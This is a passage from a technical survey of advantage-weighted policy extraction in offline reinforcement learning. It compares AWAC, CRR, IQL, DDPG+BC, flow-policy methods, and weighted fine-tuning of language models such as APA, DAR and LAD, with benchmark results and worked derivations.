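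Online training helped AWAC most when the offline data were poor. On D4RL, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100, Nair and colleagues trained AWAC on each dataset and then trained it online for 500,000 steps. With data from random behaviour, online training raised its score from 9.6 to 62.8 on Hopper and from 2.2 to 52.9 on Half-Cheetah, but only from 5.1 to 11.7 on Walker2d. AWAC also did poorly on Half-Cheetah data that mixed average and expert behaviour. Online training raised its score there from 36.8 to 41.0, while BEAR scored 51.7 with offline training alone.

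Nair and colleagues also trained three real robots, each with a mechanism that reset the scene automatically. Each robot started with demonstrations and trajectories from a cloned policy. A three-fingered claw turned a valve by 180 degrees, with 10 demonstrations and 200 trajectories. A Sawyer arm hooked a drawer handle and pulled the drawer open, with 10 demonstrations and 500 trajectories. A four-fingered hand on a Sawyer arm moved an object to the centre of a table, with 19 demonstrations but only 50 trajectories. Before practice, AWAC was about as good as the best alternative on each robot. It then improved steadily, while the other methods improved slowly or not at all.

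Because robot time is expensive, the real-robot experiments compared AWAC only with behaviour cloning and two versions of SAC. They therefore show that AWAC is practical, but the evidence that it beats AWR and ABM comes from simulation. Nair and colleagues also note that choosing how tightly to constrain the policy can be hard. They set the temperature by hand, at 0.3 for the manipulation tasks and 1 for the simulated running robots.

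### The same update, twice in one month

Both preprints date from June 2020. Nair and colleagues describe CRR as concurrent work with an equivalent policy update. The updates are equivalent only for the exponential version of CRR, since AWAC has no binary filter.

The coincidence isn't very surprising, because most of the parts already existed. AWR had the weighted likelihood, and MPO and ABM had combined exponential weights with a bootstrapped critic. Wang and colleagues trace the binary filter to earlier work by Hado van Hasselt and Marco Wiering, and to a 2017 paper on learning from demonstrations whose first author, Ashvin Nair, was later first author of the AWAC paper. The agent in those earlier methods was still collecting data, which makes a filter less important. The NeurIPS meta-review of CRR mentions concerns about novelty, but after a long discussion the reviewers decided that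 such a simple and effective method was valuable for practical use.

Wang and colleagues assumed that no further practice was possible and asked how much a policy could learn from a large fixed dataset. They therefore compared filters, used the critic again at test time, and tried bodies with up to 56 controllable joints and tasks that relied on camera images. Nair and colleagues instead treated the offline stage as preparation and cared mainly about how fast the robot improved afterwards.

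Neither paper compares AWAC with CRR. The CRR paper also doesn't compare its method with AWR or MARWIL, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out, so its case against observed returns rests on the bandit and the five-step test. The AWAC paper does include a direct comparison with AWR. AWR performed clearly worse, but mostly in a setting where the speed of learning during practice mattered most.

### Which details carry CRR's performance

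Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reimplemented CRR and seven other methods in one framework and varied the implementation details. They replaced CRR's large residual networks with a plain three-layer network, the usual choice on D4RL. CRR's total score on nine locomotion datasets rose from 525.2 before tuning to 702.3 afterwards, slightly above the 692.4 of implicit Q-learning (IQL), a leading method that also fits its policy by weighted likelihood.

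Two details accounted for most of the gain. The more important was training two critics and using the lower estimate. Removing this step from the tuned version lowered the score by 20.8%. Removing layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, lowered the score by 16.5%. The activation function, the network's initial weights and the form of the policy's distribution mattered less.

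Both details leave the weighted likelihood unchanged. Lower estimates directly counter the inflated values that Wang and colleagues had observed, and Kang and colleagues included layer normalisation for the same reason. AWAC had two critics from the start, and the original CRR network already contained layer normalisation, so part of the improvement came from restoring the layer normalisation that the simpler network had lost.

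The tuned version did less well on an RL Unplugged task that involves turning an object with a finger, where it scored 164 on average at the end of training and 240 at its best. Wang and colleagues had reported 714 for exponential weights on a task of the same name, using the best saved policy. The different scoring rules can't explain a gap this large, so the original's larger networks or other features probably matter on some tasks.

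Kang and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying CRR and IQL first, because both performed well across the two collections of data. SAC's performance varied widely between them. On six of the easier RL Unplugged tasks, where the data cover an agent's whole learning process, SAC slightly outscored CRR, with a total of 3090 to CRR's 3000. On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, most of which come from one or two fixed policies, SAC totaled only 91 to CRR's 704.

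CRR failed most clearly on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and is rewarded only at the end. CRR scored zero on five of the six datasets and 41.9 in total, compared with 384.0 for IQL. IQL also trains its policy on exponentially weighted actions, so CRR's poor results are probably due mainly to how it trains its critic.

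## Policy extraction in implicit Q-learning and its rivals

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses the same exponential weights as AWAC and CRR, but trains its critic without evaluating actions drawn from the current policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) uses only recorded actions to train the critic, yet still estimates the value of the best recorded action in a state, not just the average value.

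### Expectiles

An ordinary least-squares fit of V(s) to the Q values of the recorded actions gives their average, which is the value of behaving like μ. Q-learning needs their maximum. IQL finds a number in between by changing the loss to

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s,a) − V(s)

and 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. A squared error therefore counts τ times when the action is better than V(s) and 1 − τ times when it is worse. The V(s) with the smallest average loss is the τ-expectile of the Q values.

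Take the earlier state with μ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (1, 2, 4). At τ = 0.9 only the best action lies above V, so its records count nine times as much as the others:

V = (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 9 × 0.2 × 4) / (0.5 + 0.3 + 9 × 0.2) = 8.3/2.6 ≈ 3.19

With τ = 0.5, the estimate is the plain average, 1.9. It rises to 2.34 with τ = 0.7 and to 3.90 with τ = 0.99, close to the maximum of 4. Neumann and Peters had also estimated V as a weighted average that favours good actions, but with exponential weights.

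A very high τ makes V depend on the few records with the highest Q values, including any whose values the critic overestimates. Kostrikov and colleagues note that it also makes V harder to fit. They set τ by hand, to 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the other tasks.

### Good actions and lucky outcomes

A simpler design would fit a single function Q to an upper expectile of r + γQ(s′,a′). This target varies with the quality of the recorded next action a′, which the expectile is meant to exploit, but chance in the next state s′ may also add unwanted variation.

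Suppose throwing the cup leads to a state worth 10 one time in ten and to a worthless one otherwise, while another action always leads to a state worth 4. The throw is worth 1 on average, but the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 5, because one success with nine times the weight balances nine failures. Judged by that expectile, the throw would look better than the safe action.

IQL avoids this by alternating between two fits. V(s) is the expectile of Q(s,a) over recorded actions, as above. Q(s,a) comes from minimising the ordinary squared error

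(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²

which averages over the next states, so the throw gets its true value of 1. Neither loss contains a policy, and neither evaluates Q at an action outside the data.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided both fits are exact. However, if a state appears only once in the data, V equals Q there at any τ unless the network generalises across similar states. The critic therefore relies on generalisation much as AWR's policy does.

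The policy appears only in the extraction step, which maximises

Σᵢ exp((Q(sᵢ,aᵢ) − V(sᵢ))/β) log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

Taken literally, the paper's pseudocode would minimise this expression, because it subtracts the gradient. Kostrikov and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for the mazes and about 0.33 for the running robots, and capped the weights at 100. V is now an upper expectile, but the exponentiated target is unchanged because V cancels within a state.

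### Joining parts of different trajectories

In a hypothetical maze, ten junctions separate the start from the goal. At each junction, half of the recorded trajectories turn the right way, and the other half reach a dead end. Reaching the goal earns 10 points, without discounting. Under μ, the start is worth 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01, so a small error in the critic can hide the better turn. With τ = 0.9, each junction retains 90% of the next one's value instead of half, and the start is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5. No single trajectory needs to make all ten correct turns, as long as each one appears somewhere in the data.

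Kostrikov and colleagues showed the same effect in a small U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 trajectories of random moves. They compared IQL with a one-step method, which estimates the value of μ and then improves on μ once. The one-step values shrank quickly with distance from the goal and produced a poor policy, while IQL's values closely matched the optimal ones.

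The D4RL results below include a one-step method that, like implicit Q-learning, extracts its policy with exponential weights, so comparing the two mostly means comparing their critics. CQL (conservative Q-learning) trains its critic to give low values to actions outside the data. Each maze dataset contributes at most 100 points to the total score.

| Datasets | Cloning | One-step | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
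|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine locomotion datasets | 466.7 | 684.6 | 450.7 | 698.5 | 692.4 |
| Two small mazes | 100.2 | 125.0 | 106.0 | 158.0 | 149.7 |
| Two medium mazes | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 114.9 | 141.2 |
| Two large mazes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 30.7 | 87.1 |

Many of the locomotion trajectories are already close to optimal, so improving on μ once works nearly as well as doing so repeatedly. The medium and large maze datasets contain few or no such trajectories, and there the one-step method almost never reached the goal. IQL also trained faster than CQL, taking 20 minutes for a million updates compared with 80.

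After a million further steps of practice, IQL's total score on the six mazes rose from 370.1 to 473.7, while AWAC's stayed at about 108. On three tasks with a simulated hand, IQL's score rose from 38.1 to 124.0 and AWAC's from 46.7 to 103.1.

### The same critic with a different extraction step

IQL's critic doesn't depend on the policy, so researchers can train it once and then compare several ways of extracting a policy from it. Park, Frans and colleagues did this with three extraction methods in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024). The first was weighted regression, as used in AWR and IQL.

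The second, DDPG+BC, follows the critic's gradient. It maximises the average of

Q(s, a_π(s)) + α log π(a|s)

where a_π(s) is the policy's mean action and a is the recorded one. The first term asks the critic how its score would change if the action moved slightly, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the score. The second term is behaviour cloning, and α sets its strength. The third method trains an unweighted clone, draws several actions from it and takes the one with the highest Q.

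Park and colleagues did 15,488 training runs in eight environments, tuned each extraction method separately, and varied how much data the critic and the policy were trained on. The scores below all use IQL's critic and are averaged over the different amounts of data.

| Task | Weighted regression | DDPG+BC | Best of several samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
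| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Large ant maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, varying goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, D4RL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Two-legged walker, D4RL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Manipulation from images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The study tested each task with two critics, for a total of 16 settings. DDPG+BC performed about as well as weighted regression or better in 15 of them. The exception was manipulation from images with IQL's critic.

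Changing the extraction step often made a bigger difference than changing the critic. On the walker with exploratory data, replacing IQL's critic with one that estimates the value of μ lowered weighted regression's score only from 99 to 94, whereas replacing weighted regression with DDPG+BC raised the score to 191. In the large ant maze, however, every extraction method scored zero with the simpler critic, because no extraction step can recover information that the critic lacks.

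In the ant maze with varying goals, more data for the policy helped weighted regression at every temperature, while more data for the critic made comparatively little difference. DDPG+BC could benefit from either, depending on α. With a moderate α, it did well even when the policy and the critic both had only 100,000 records. Park and colleagues conclude that practitioners should always prefer DDPG+BC to weighted cloning. Their own table does not support so strong a claim for the last task, but the evidence favours DDPG+BC as a default for continuous control.

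### A few records carry the weight

One cause of the weakness is easy to quantify. The effective sample size of N weighted records is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size of N weighted records equals N when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single record dominates. Park and colleagues give the example of a record with weight e¹⁰ next to others with weight e². One record with weight e¹⁰ and 99 with weight e² have an effective sample size of about 1.07.

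In the three-action state with 1,000 records, n_eff is about 341 at β = 1 and 214 at β = 0.5. It can't fall below 200 because 200 records tie for the highest advantage, but real advantages rarely tie. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, n_eff as a fraction of a very large dataset is exp(−σ²/β²), which is 37% when β = σ but less than 2% when β = σ/2.

With a high β, the policy copies too much mediocre behaviour, while a low β trains a large network on a small part of the data. At a temperature of about 0.33, with 100,000 records from the ant maze, Park and colleagues saw the training loss fall while the loss on held-out data rose, a clear sign of overfitting. Capping the weights, as AWR does, only reduces the problem. Drawing records in proportion to their weights, instead of multiplying their losses by those weights, doesn't solve it either, because the same few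 records keep coming up.

DDPG+BC has no such weights. Every recorded state contributes a gradient from the critic, including states where the recorded action was poor.

### The slope of the critic

Weighted regression also evaluates the critic only at recorded actions and uses only its value there, not its slope. Suppose a policy sets the grip height a of a robot arm, the critic is Q(a) = −(a − 0.8)², and the recorded heights range from 0.2 to 0.6. A weighted average of those heights can't exceed 0.6, whatever the temperature. But the critic's slope at 0.6 is +0.4, which indicates that a higher grip would be better.

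If the cloning term is a squared penalty α(a − 0.4)², DDPG+BC maximises

−(a − 0.8)² − α(a − 0.4)²

and chooses a = (0.8 + 0.4α)/(1 + α). This is 0.6 at α = 1 and 0.72 at α = 0.25, outside the recorded range. On the exploratory walker data Park and colleagues found that the actions of the weighted policy clustered near the middle of the permitted range, while those of DDPG+BC spread out much further. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 still didn't give weighted regression a strong score.

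Leaving the recorded range also caused the problem with the flick of the cup. If the critic's slope at 0.6 is an artefact of extrapolation, following it makes the policy worse, and α has to be large enough to prevent that. The comparison therefore shows that, with a tuned α, these critics were usually accurate enough just outside the data for their slopes to be worth using.

A further experiment supports this reading. Park and colleagues shifted each action of trained IQL policies slightly along the critic's gradient at run time, without retraining. This improved results on many of eight tasks, so the critic contained useful information that the weighted policies had not captured.

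Some of the remaining errors arose in states outside the original dataset. When IQL policies continued training by interacting with the environment, they often came closer to an expert's actions in the states they visited, while their accuracy on states from the dataset hardly changed. Better extraction within the data would not have fixed those errors, but data covering more states helped, even when its actions were noisier.

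The last cause Park and colleagues name is that a flexible network can end up simply cloning the data, which is also the cause behind Kozakowski and colleagues' theorem.

### Weighted regression with flow policies

A bell-curve policy handicaps weighted regression when good actions form several clusters. Many newer robot policies are flows, which start from random noise and turn it into an action over several steps. To train one, we mix a recorded action a with noise ε,

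a_t = (1 − t)ε + ta

for a random t between 0 and 1, and fit a network v to the direction a − ε by least squares. Multiplying each squared error by exp(A/β) gives a weighted version. For any given state this has the same effect as drawing the actions from the exponentiated target, so a sufficiently flexible flow can match the target however many peaks it has.

Flows also make the rival method of following the critic's gradient harder, because it requires differentiating through every generation step. One solution is to train a second network, the actor, that produces an action in a single step. The actor maximises the critic's score while staying close to the flow's output.

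Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Flow Policy*, used weighted regression for the flow and the critic's gradient for the actor. Their default weight isn't an exponential but

σ((Q(s,a) − Q(s,a_π))/β)

where σ is the logistic function, a_π is an action from the actor, and the method also rescales Q to a standard size. This has the form of the Bradley–Terry probability that the recorded action beats the actor's. For much worse actions it is nearly the same as the exponential weight, but for better ones it levels off at 1, which makes it a smooth alternative to capping.

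Across 65 OGBench tasks, the logistic weight averaged 38.6 and the exponential weight 35.9. The exponential weight scored higher in five of the 13 task groups, mostly by small margins. The logistic weight scored much higher with noisy data on moving three cubes (24.5 to 11.2) and on steering a humanoid through a medium-sized maze (72.0 to 60.9). These weights shaped only the flow that restrains the actor, so the test shows how to choose weights for a supporting policy rather than for the final one.

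The same experiments allow a comparison between the two kinds of policy. Across OGBench the actor averaged 53.2, the weighted flow on its own 33.1 and IQL 20.4. The flow sometimes did as well as the actor:

| Task group | Weighted flow alone | Actor guided by the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one cube, noisy data | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Scene with several objects | 57.6 | 53.5 |
| Large ant maze, exploratory data | 89.3 | 91.9 |
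| Moving one cube, ordinary data | 39.7 | 98.8 |
| Ant playing football | 10.3 | 57.9 |
| Giant ant maze | 0.8 | 27.9 |

It's less clear how much the weights contribute to the actor's performance. Without them the method becomes flow Q-learning (FQL), which averaged 46.7. But on some tasks Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues also changed the critic's target, averaging the critic's scores for two actions, one from the actor and one from the weighted flow. On the task of moving two cubes, the full method scored 47.2 with this change and about 28 without it, while FQL scored 29. On this task the weighted flow helped by giving the critic more conservative targets, and keeping the actor close to the flow brought no gain by itself.

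### Weights on newly generated actions

In *OGPO*, Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) compared extraction methods for robots that continue to practise. They started with flow policies trained by behaviour cloning and used three simulated tasks: inserting a square peg, hanging up a tool, and passing an object between two arms. For each state from the buffer, the current policy generated a group of new actions and the critic scored them. The weights therefore applied to fresh samples, as in MPO, and there were always several actions to compare in each state.

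The weighted flow loss failed on all three tasks, even with β tuned for each. OGPO's update is a version of PPO that treats the generation steps as a sequence of decisions. It multiplies the change in their likelihood by the advantage itself, which can be negative. This update learned all three tasks when combined with a conservative estimate of the advantage from ten critics.

Two intermediate versions help explain the difference. The first kept OGPO's likelihoods but used exponential weights, and it did better than the weighted flow loss but worse than OGPO. The second also dropped the samples with negative advantages, which improved results because the exponential weights had still been raising the likelihood of bad actions. Even so, it didn't always succeed at hanging up the tool. A shortage of alternative actions can't explain these results, so the form of the loss and the lack of negative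 weights both seem to matter.

Negative weights mattered most when the robot had to unlearn something. Removing them from OGPO made little difference on the peg and tool tasks but hurt performance on the two-armed task, where, according to Patil and colleagues, success depends on avoiding bad behaviors from the original demonstrations.

In this setting, differentiating the critic through the whole flow gave unstable gradients and often failed completely. Patil and colleagues add that the critic's gradient can be inaccurate when a robot is touching objects, since a tiny movement may decide whether a peg goes in. So the advice to follow the critic's gradient doesn't automatically apply to multi-step flows or to tasks with a lot of contact.

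### Reaching the target without weights

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) provides good evidence that these failures come from trying to fit the exponentiated target with weights, not from the target itself. Its method has the same target, μ(a|s) exp(A/β)/Z(s), but trains on every action with equal weight.

The flow receives a label y, which is the action's advantage plus normal noise with variance σ². It learns which actions go with high labels and which with low ones. By Bayes' rule the slope of log π(a|s,y) with respect to the action is the slope of log μ(a|s) plus (y − A)∇A/σ². Subtracting the slope for a low label y₋ from that for a high label y₊ leaves

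(y₊ − y₋) ∇A(s,a)/σ²

Multiplying this by σ²/(β(y₊ − y₋)) gives ∇A/β, and adding ∇A/β to the slope of log μ gives the slope of the log target. The policy can therefore move towards better actions without differentiating the critic. The identity is exact for finished actions, but the method applies the correction throughout generation, when the action is still partly noise, so it only approximates the target.

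Labels alone work poorly because the network tends to ignore them when each state has only one recorded action. Zhou and Levine therefore sampled extra actions from an unweighted clone and scored those with the critic too. They also trained the labelled part of the network only to correct the clone's output. Performance rose with the number of extra actions and levelled off at about seven.

The comparison used the same IQL critic for every extraction method, on 26 manipulation tasks with rewards only for success. The weighted flow and a flow version of CRR's binary filter did poorly compared with a method that follows the critic's gradient through a one-step approximation of the flow. Advantage guidance did better than all of them. It has the same target as AWR, but it uses several actions per state and doesn't concentrate the training signal on a few records. The comparison can't separate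 the effects of these two differences from the effect of the guidance itself.

Sampling many actions from a behavior-cloned policy and picking the one with the highest Q-value was also a strong competitor to advantage guidance. With enough samples, it performed slightly better on the 20 OGBench tasks, where the data come from scripted robots pursuing random goals. On the six tasks with near-expert demonstrations, advantage guidance performed better even when the other method used many samples, and it needed much less computation at run time.

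Zhou and Levine cite π*₀.₆, a large robot model from 2025, as an example of a policy trained with a binary label instead of a numerical advantage. The model follows language instructions and learns from its own experience.

### Distant goals and the value of the next state

Weighted regression remains common in goal-reaching, where one policy must be able to reach any state in the data. Some methods avoid learning Q by using V(s′) − V(s) as the advantage, where both values refer to the same goal. The correct one-step advantage is r + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), where the expectation is over possible next states. Leaving out r and γ has little effect if the reward is the same everywhere except at the goal and γ is close to 1.

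Replacing the average with the one observed next state is riskier, because the exponential gives lucky outcomes disproportionate weight. With the earlier throw and β = 1, the throw's average weight is proportional to 0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,200, while the safe action's is proportional to e⁴, or about 55. Weights based on Q would instead favour the safe action by a factor of 20. Using a single next state therefore undoes the benefit of fitting V and Q separately. The bias from luck disappears only if each action always leads to the same next state.

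Advantage weighting also becomes less effective far from the goal. If reaching the goal earns 1 point and γ = 0.99, a state d steps away has a value of 0.99^d. A wasted step lowers this value by 0.009 at a distance of 10, but by only 0.00007 at 500. With β = 0.01, a useful step gets about 2.5 times the weight of a wasted one at a distance of 10, but only 1.007 times the weight at 500. Far from the goal, the weighted policy therefore learns little more than a behavioral clone does.

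Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, prove a bound on this effect. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest Q of the supported actions for a given goal. The average squared distance between the exponentiated target and a clone that ignores the goal is at most

E[Δ²]/(8β²) + I(A;G|S)

where the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. The second term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the goal reveals about the recorded action. It can't grow as the goals in training become more distant, and it shrinks when different routes lead to the same place. The policy may then hardly respond to the goal at all.

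One remedy is to compare longer stretches of a trajectory. Subgoal advantage-weighted bootstrapping (SAW), an earlier method by Zhou and Kao, trains a policy for distant goals to copy the actions of a second policy that aims at a nearby waypoint. It weights each waypoint s_w by the exponential of V(s_w) − V(s). In the example above, moving from 500 steps away to 450 raises the value by 0.0043, which gives a weight of about 1.5 at β = 0.01, compared with 1.007 for a single step. But a waypoint that the robot reached by luck still gets too much weight.

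In a giant maze with a simulated humanoid, SAW succeeded 35% of the time, while none of six other methods exceeded 12%. On a puzzle with a three-by-three grid, it succeeded only 9% of the time, compared with 95% for a goal-reaching version of IQL. Zhou and colleagues improved SAW by also training the policy to match the short-range policy's response to small changes in the state. This raised success from 4% to 30% at moving up to three cubes, and from 73% to 87% in the giant ant maze.

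### Where the weights still help

The evidence against weighted regression is strongest when the data are poor, the actions are continuous and the critic is accurate near the data. Weighted regression does better when the data include good actions for most states. On 21 tasks from Minari, the successor to D4RL, the weighted flow of Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues averaged 71.6, close to the actor's 74.1, and its updates didn't require the critic's gradient.

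Simple weights can also stabilize a more aggressive method, OGPO, which exploits its critic so heavily that the policy sometimes learns to rush a task and fail. Patil and colleagues counter this by adding a cloning loss on successful trajectories only, which amounts to a weight of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The added loss consistently sped up learning and improved the final policy.

Finally, DDPG+BC uses the critic's gradient with respect to the action, which exists only when actions are continuous. A language model chooses among discrete tokens, so DDPG+BC can't be applied to it in its usual form. A weighted likelihood can still be used because it needs only the probability of the recorded text.

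## Weighted fine-tuning of language and image models

When the recorded actions are a language model's responses, weighted regression becomes supervised fine-tuning in which some responses count more than others. An early related method, from 2016, used the exponentiated reward to sample training examples from the target distribution instead of weighting them.

### Training on deliberately imperfect outputs

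Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, worked on speech recognition and translation, where every input comes with a correct output a*. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of a* and treats all other outputs as equally wrong, whether they differ from it by one word or by twenty. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood (RAML) instead trains the model on a random output drawn from

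q(a|a*) = exp(r(a,a*)/β) / Z

where r is minus the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the two sequences. This is the exponentiated target with a uniform μ. To sample from it, RAML estimates how many sequences lie at each distance from a*, multiplies each count by exp(−distance/β), picks a distance in proportion to the result and then makes that many random edits.

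Training minimises the KL divergence with the target distribution q as its first argument, as in weighted regression. Because q stays fixed, the model can start from random parameters. Earlier methods that optimised such rewards directly had to start from a model already trained by maximum likelihood.

On the TIMIT speech benchmark, RAML lowered the error rate in recognising individual sounds from 22.2% to 19.9% at β = 0.9. The gain in English–French translation was smaller, from 36.5 to 36.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Norouzi and colleagues were surprised that the best speech model almost never saw a correct output during training.

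The paper's temperatures are hard to compare with others. With 61 possible sounds and a sequence of 20, about 2,500 sequences are one edit away from a*. The formula implies that together they should outweigh a* by about 470 to 1 at β = 0.6, yet the paper reports that over 60% of the outputs stayed unchanged. The experiments presumably used a different temperature scale.

### Advantage-weighted regression as a baseline in 2023

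RAML needs a correct answer to measure distance from, which open-ended prompts don't have. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model instead and ran AWR as a baseline for its own method, APA. An appliedAI commentary calls this the first use of AWR in language modelling, to its author's knowledge.

In each round, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a value network helps estimate an advantage for every token. The two methods then aim at different targets:

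- AWR: π_old(a|s) exp(A/β)/Z(s), where π_old is the policy from the previous round;
- APA: π_init(a|s) exp(A/β)/Z(s), where π_init is the model before reinforcement learning.

AWR's rounds therefore compound, as they do in repeated reward-weighted regression, and nothing pulls the policy back towards the initial model. Zhu and colleagues blame this moving target for AWR's instability. APA keeps the initial model in the target and minimises the squared difference

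(log π_θ(a|s) − log π_init(a|s) − A/β)²

which treats Z(s) as 1.

AWR's results were mixed. When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained to answer StackExchange questions, AWR was somewhat unstable at every setting and reached a lower reward than APA. On another 7-billion-parameter model, AWR's reward dropped immediately. But when models with 125 million and 1 billion parameters were trained to be helpful and harmless, AWR stayed stable while PPO deteriorated. AWR also did better than APA in offline training on a fixed set of responses, although offline training added little after supervised fine-tuning.

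The moving target may be only part of the reason AWR did poorly. AWR's loss exploded at β = 0.1, so Zhu and colleagues ran it at β = 1 while APA used 0.1. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 1 has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Peng and colleagues had capped their weights at 20, but the loss Zhu and colleagues give for AWR has no cap. The appliedAI commentary adds that the poor result is unsurprising because the test used only fresh data, and reusing old data was one of AWR's main innovations.

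### Direct Advantage Regression

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, keep AWR's loss but penalise distance from two policies: the fixed reference π_ref and the current policy π_t, which writes the responses. Let β be the total strength of the penalties and ρ the share that applies to the reference. The objective is then

E[A(s,a)] − ρβ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1 − ρ)β D_KL(π ‖ π_t)

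and its solution is proportional to

π_ref(a|s)^ρ π_t(a|s)^(1−ρ) exp(A(s,a)/β)

The responses come from π_t, so dividing by π_t gives the weight for each one:

(π_ref(a|s)/π_t(a|s))^ρ exp(A(s,a)/β)

A response gets a lower weight if it has become much more likely than it was under the reference. If the advantages stayed constant, repeated rounds would converge to π_ref exp(A/(ρβ))/Z instead of drifting indefinitely, which addresses the problem Zhu and colleagues identified.

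Direct Advantage Regression (DAR) samples several responses per prompt, scores each and subtracts their mean score, so it doesn't need a value network. It then rescales the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and caps the combined weight at 20. In the main experiments, Qwen2-72B-Instruct scored the responses of the smaller Qwen2-7B. GPT-4-Turbo judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of the reference model:

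| Method | Supervision during training | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed data | Human preferences | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on new responses | AI preferences | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | AI scores | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO, a policy-gradient method | AI scores | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several responses | AI scores | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
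| DAR | AI scores | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |

DAR did best on all three tasks, but on summaries it practically tied with fine-tuning on the best response, which uses no exponential weights. That method's summaries were much longer, though, averaging 409 characters to DAR's 250. PPO scored surprisingly low, below even DPO on fixed data for two of the tasks, so its scores are weak evidence of how DAR compares with a well-tuned PPO.

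The cap on weights may explain the near-tie. In a test on helpfulness, DAR did best with a total β of 0.05. At that temperature, a response with an advantage 0.15 standard deviations above average already gets the maximum weight of 20, while one equally far below gets 0.05 (ignoring the factor for the reference policy). DAR then behaves much like CRR's binary filter, training on above-average responses and almost ignoring the rest.

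In a second experiment, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses of Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 8.40 to 8.53 with DAR and to 8.50 with RLOO, a difference well within the error bars. (The text of the paper gives DAR's score as 8.57, but its table has 8.53.)

He and colleagues also compared scores with preferences as AI supervision. They asked ten language models either to score two responses separately or to pick the better one. The scores agreed with human choices more often than the direct picks did, for every model and task with usable results. For Qwen2-72B-Instruct on harmlessness, agreement was 73.9% with scores and 67.2% with direct picks. Methods that learned from scores needed three to five times fewer annotations than those that learned from AI preferences. A scalar score can be the better signal when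 the judge is a language model, but these results don't show that human judges would be more accurate if they gave scores.

### Learning the distribution of advantages

*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) keeps the exponentiated target but changes how the policy fits it. The rewards come from automatic checkers that test whether a mathematical answer is right or a program works. The main baseline is GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of responses per prompt and compares each reward with the group's average.

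Let w = exp(A/β), and let f be a convex function with f(1) = 0. Learning Advantage Distributions (LAD) minimises

E[w f(π_θ(a|s) / (w π_old(a|s)))]

over responses drawn from π_old. With f(u) = −log u, the only part that depends on θ is −w log π_θ(a|s), so AWR is a special case. In their main experiments Li and Li instead chose f to give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. At the start of a round, when π_θ = π_old, this replaces the weight w with log((1 + w)/2), up to a constant factor:

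| A/β | AWR weight | LAD weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.14 | −0.57 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 55 | 3.3 |

LAD therefore lowers the probability of bad responses directly, though the weight never falls below −0.69. For good responses, the weight grows roughly in proportion to the advantage instead of exponentially. As a response's probability approaches w times its old value, the weight shrinks to zero, so training stops raising that probability.

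Li and Li first tested LAD on a task with 50 possible actions and a target distribution with three peaks. LAD recovered all three peaks, while GRPO put nearly all its probability on one action, even with a KL penalty that gave it the same theoretical optimum.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 40.1% with LAD, 37.3% with GRPO and 38.5% with the best of the methods designed to preserve diversity. In a separate experiment on programming, LAD reached a Codeforces rating of 1534, compared with 1355 for GRPO. GPT-4-Turbo also scored LAD's solutions to competition problems as more diverse, with an average of 2.58 compared with 2.04 for GRPO's.

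The Jensen–Shannon version also did better in mathematics than versions based on either direction of the KL divergence, one of which corresponds to AWR. Li and Li argue that this is because minimising a KL divergence doesn't necessarily make the two distributions equal. In theory that can't be the reason, since a KL divergence is zero only when they are equal. The AWR version more likely did worse because exponential weights let a few responses dominate. All the experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and Li and Li leave tasks without an automatic checker to future work.

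### Moving the baseline

LAD gets its negative weights from the choice of divergence. A simpler way is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied the objective

E[(r(s,a) − V) log π(a|s)]

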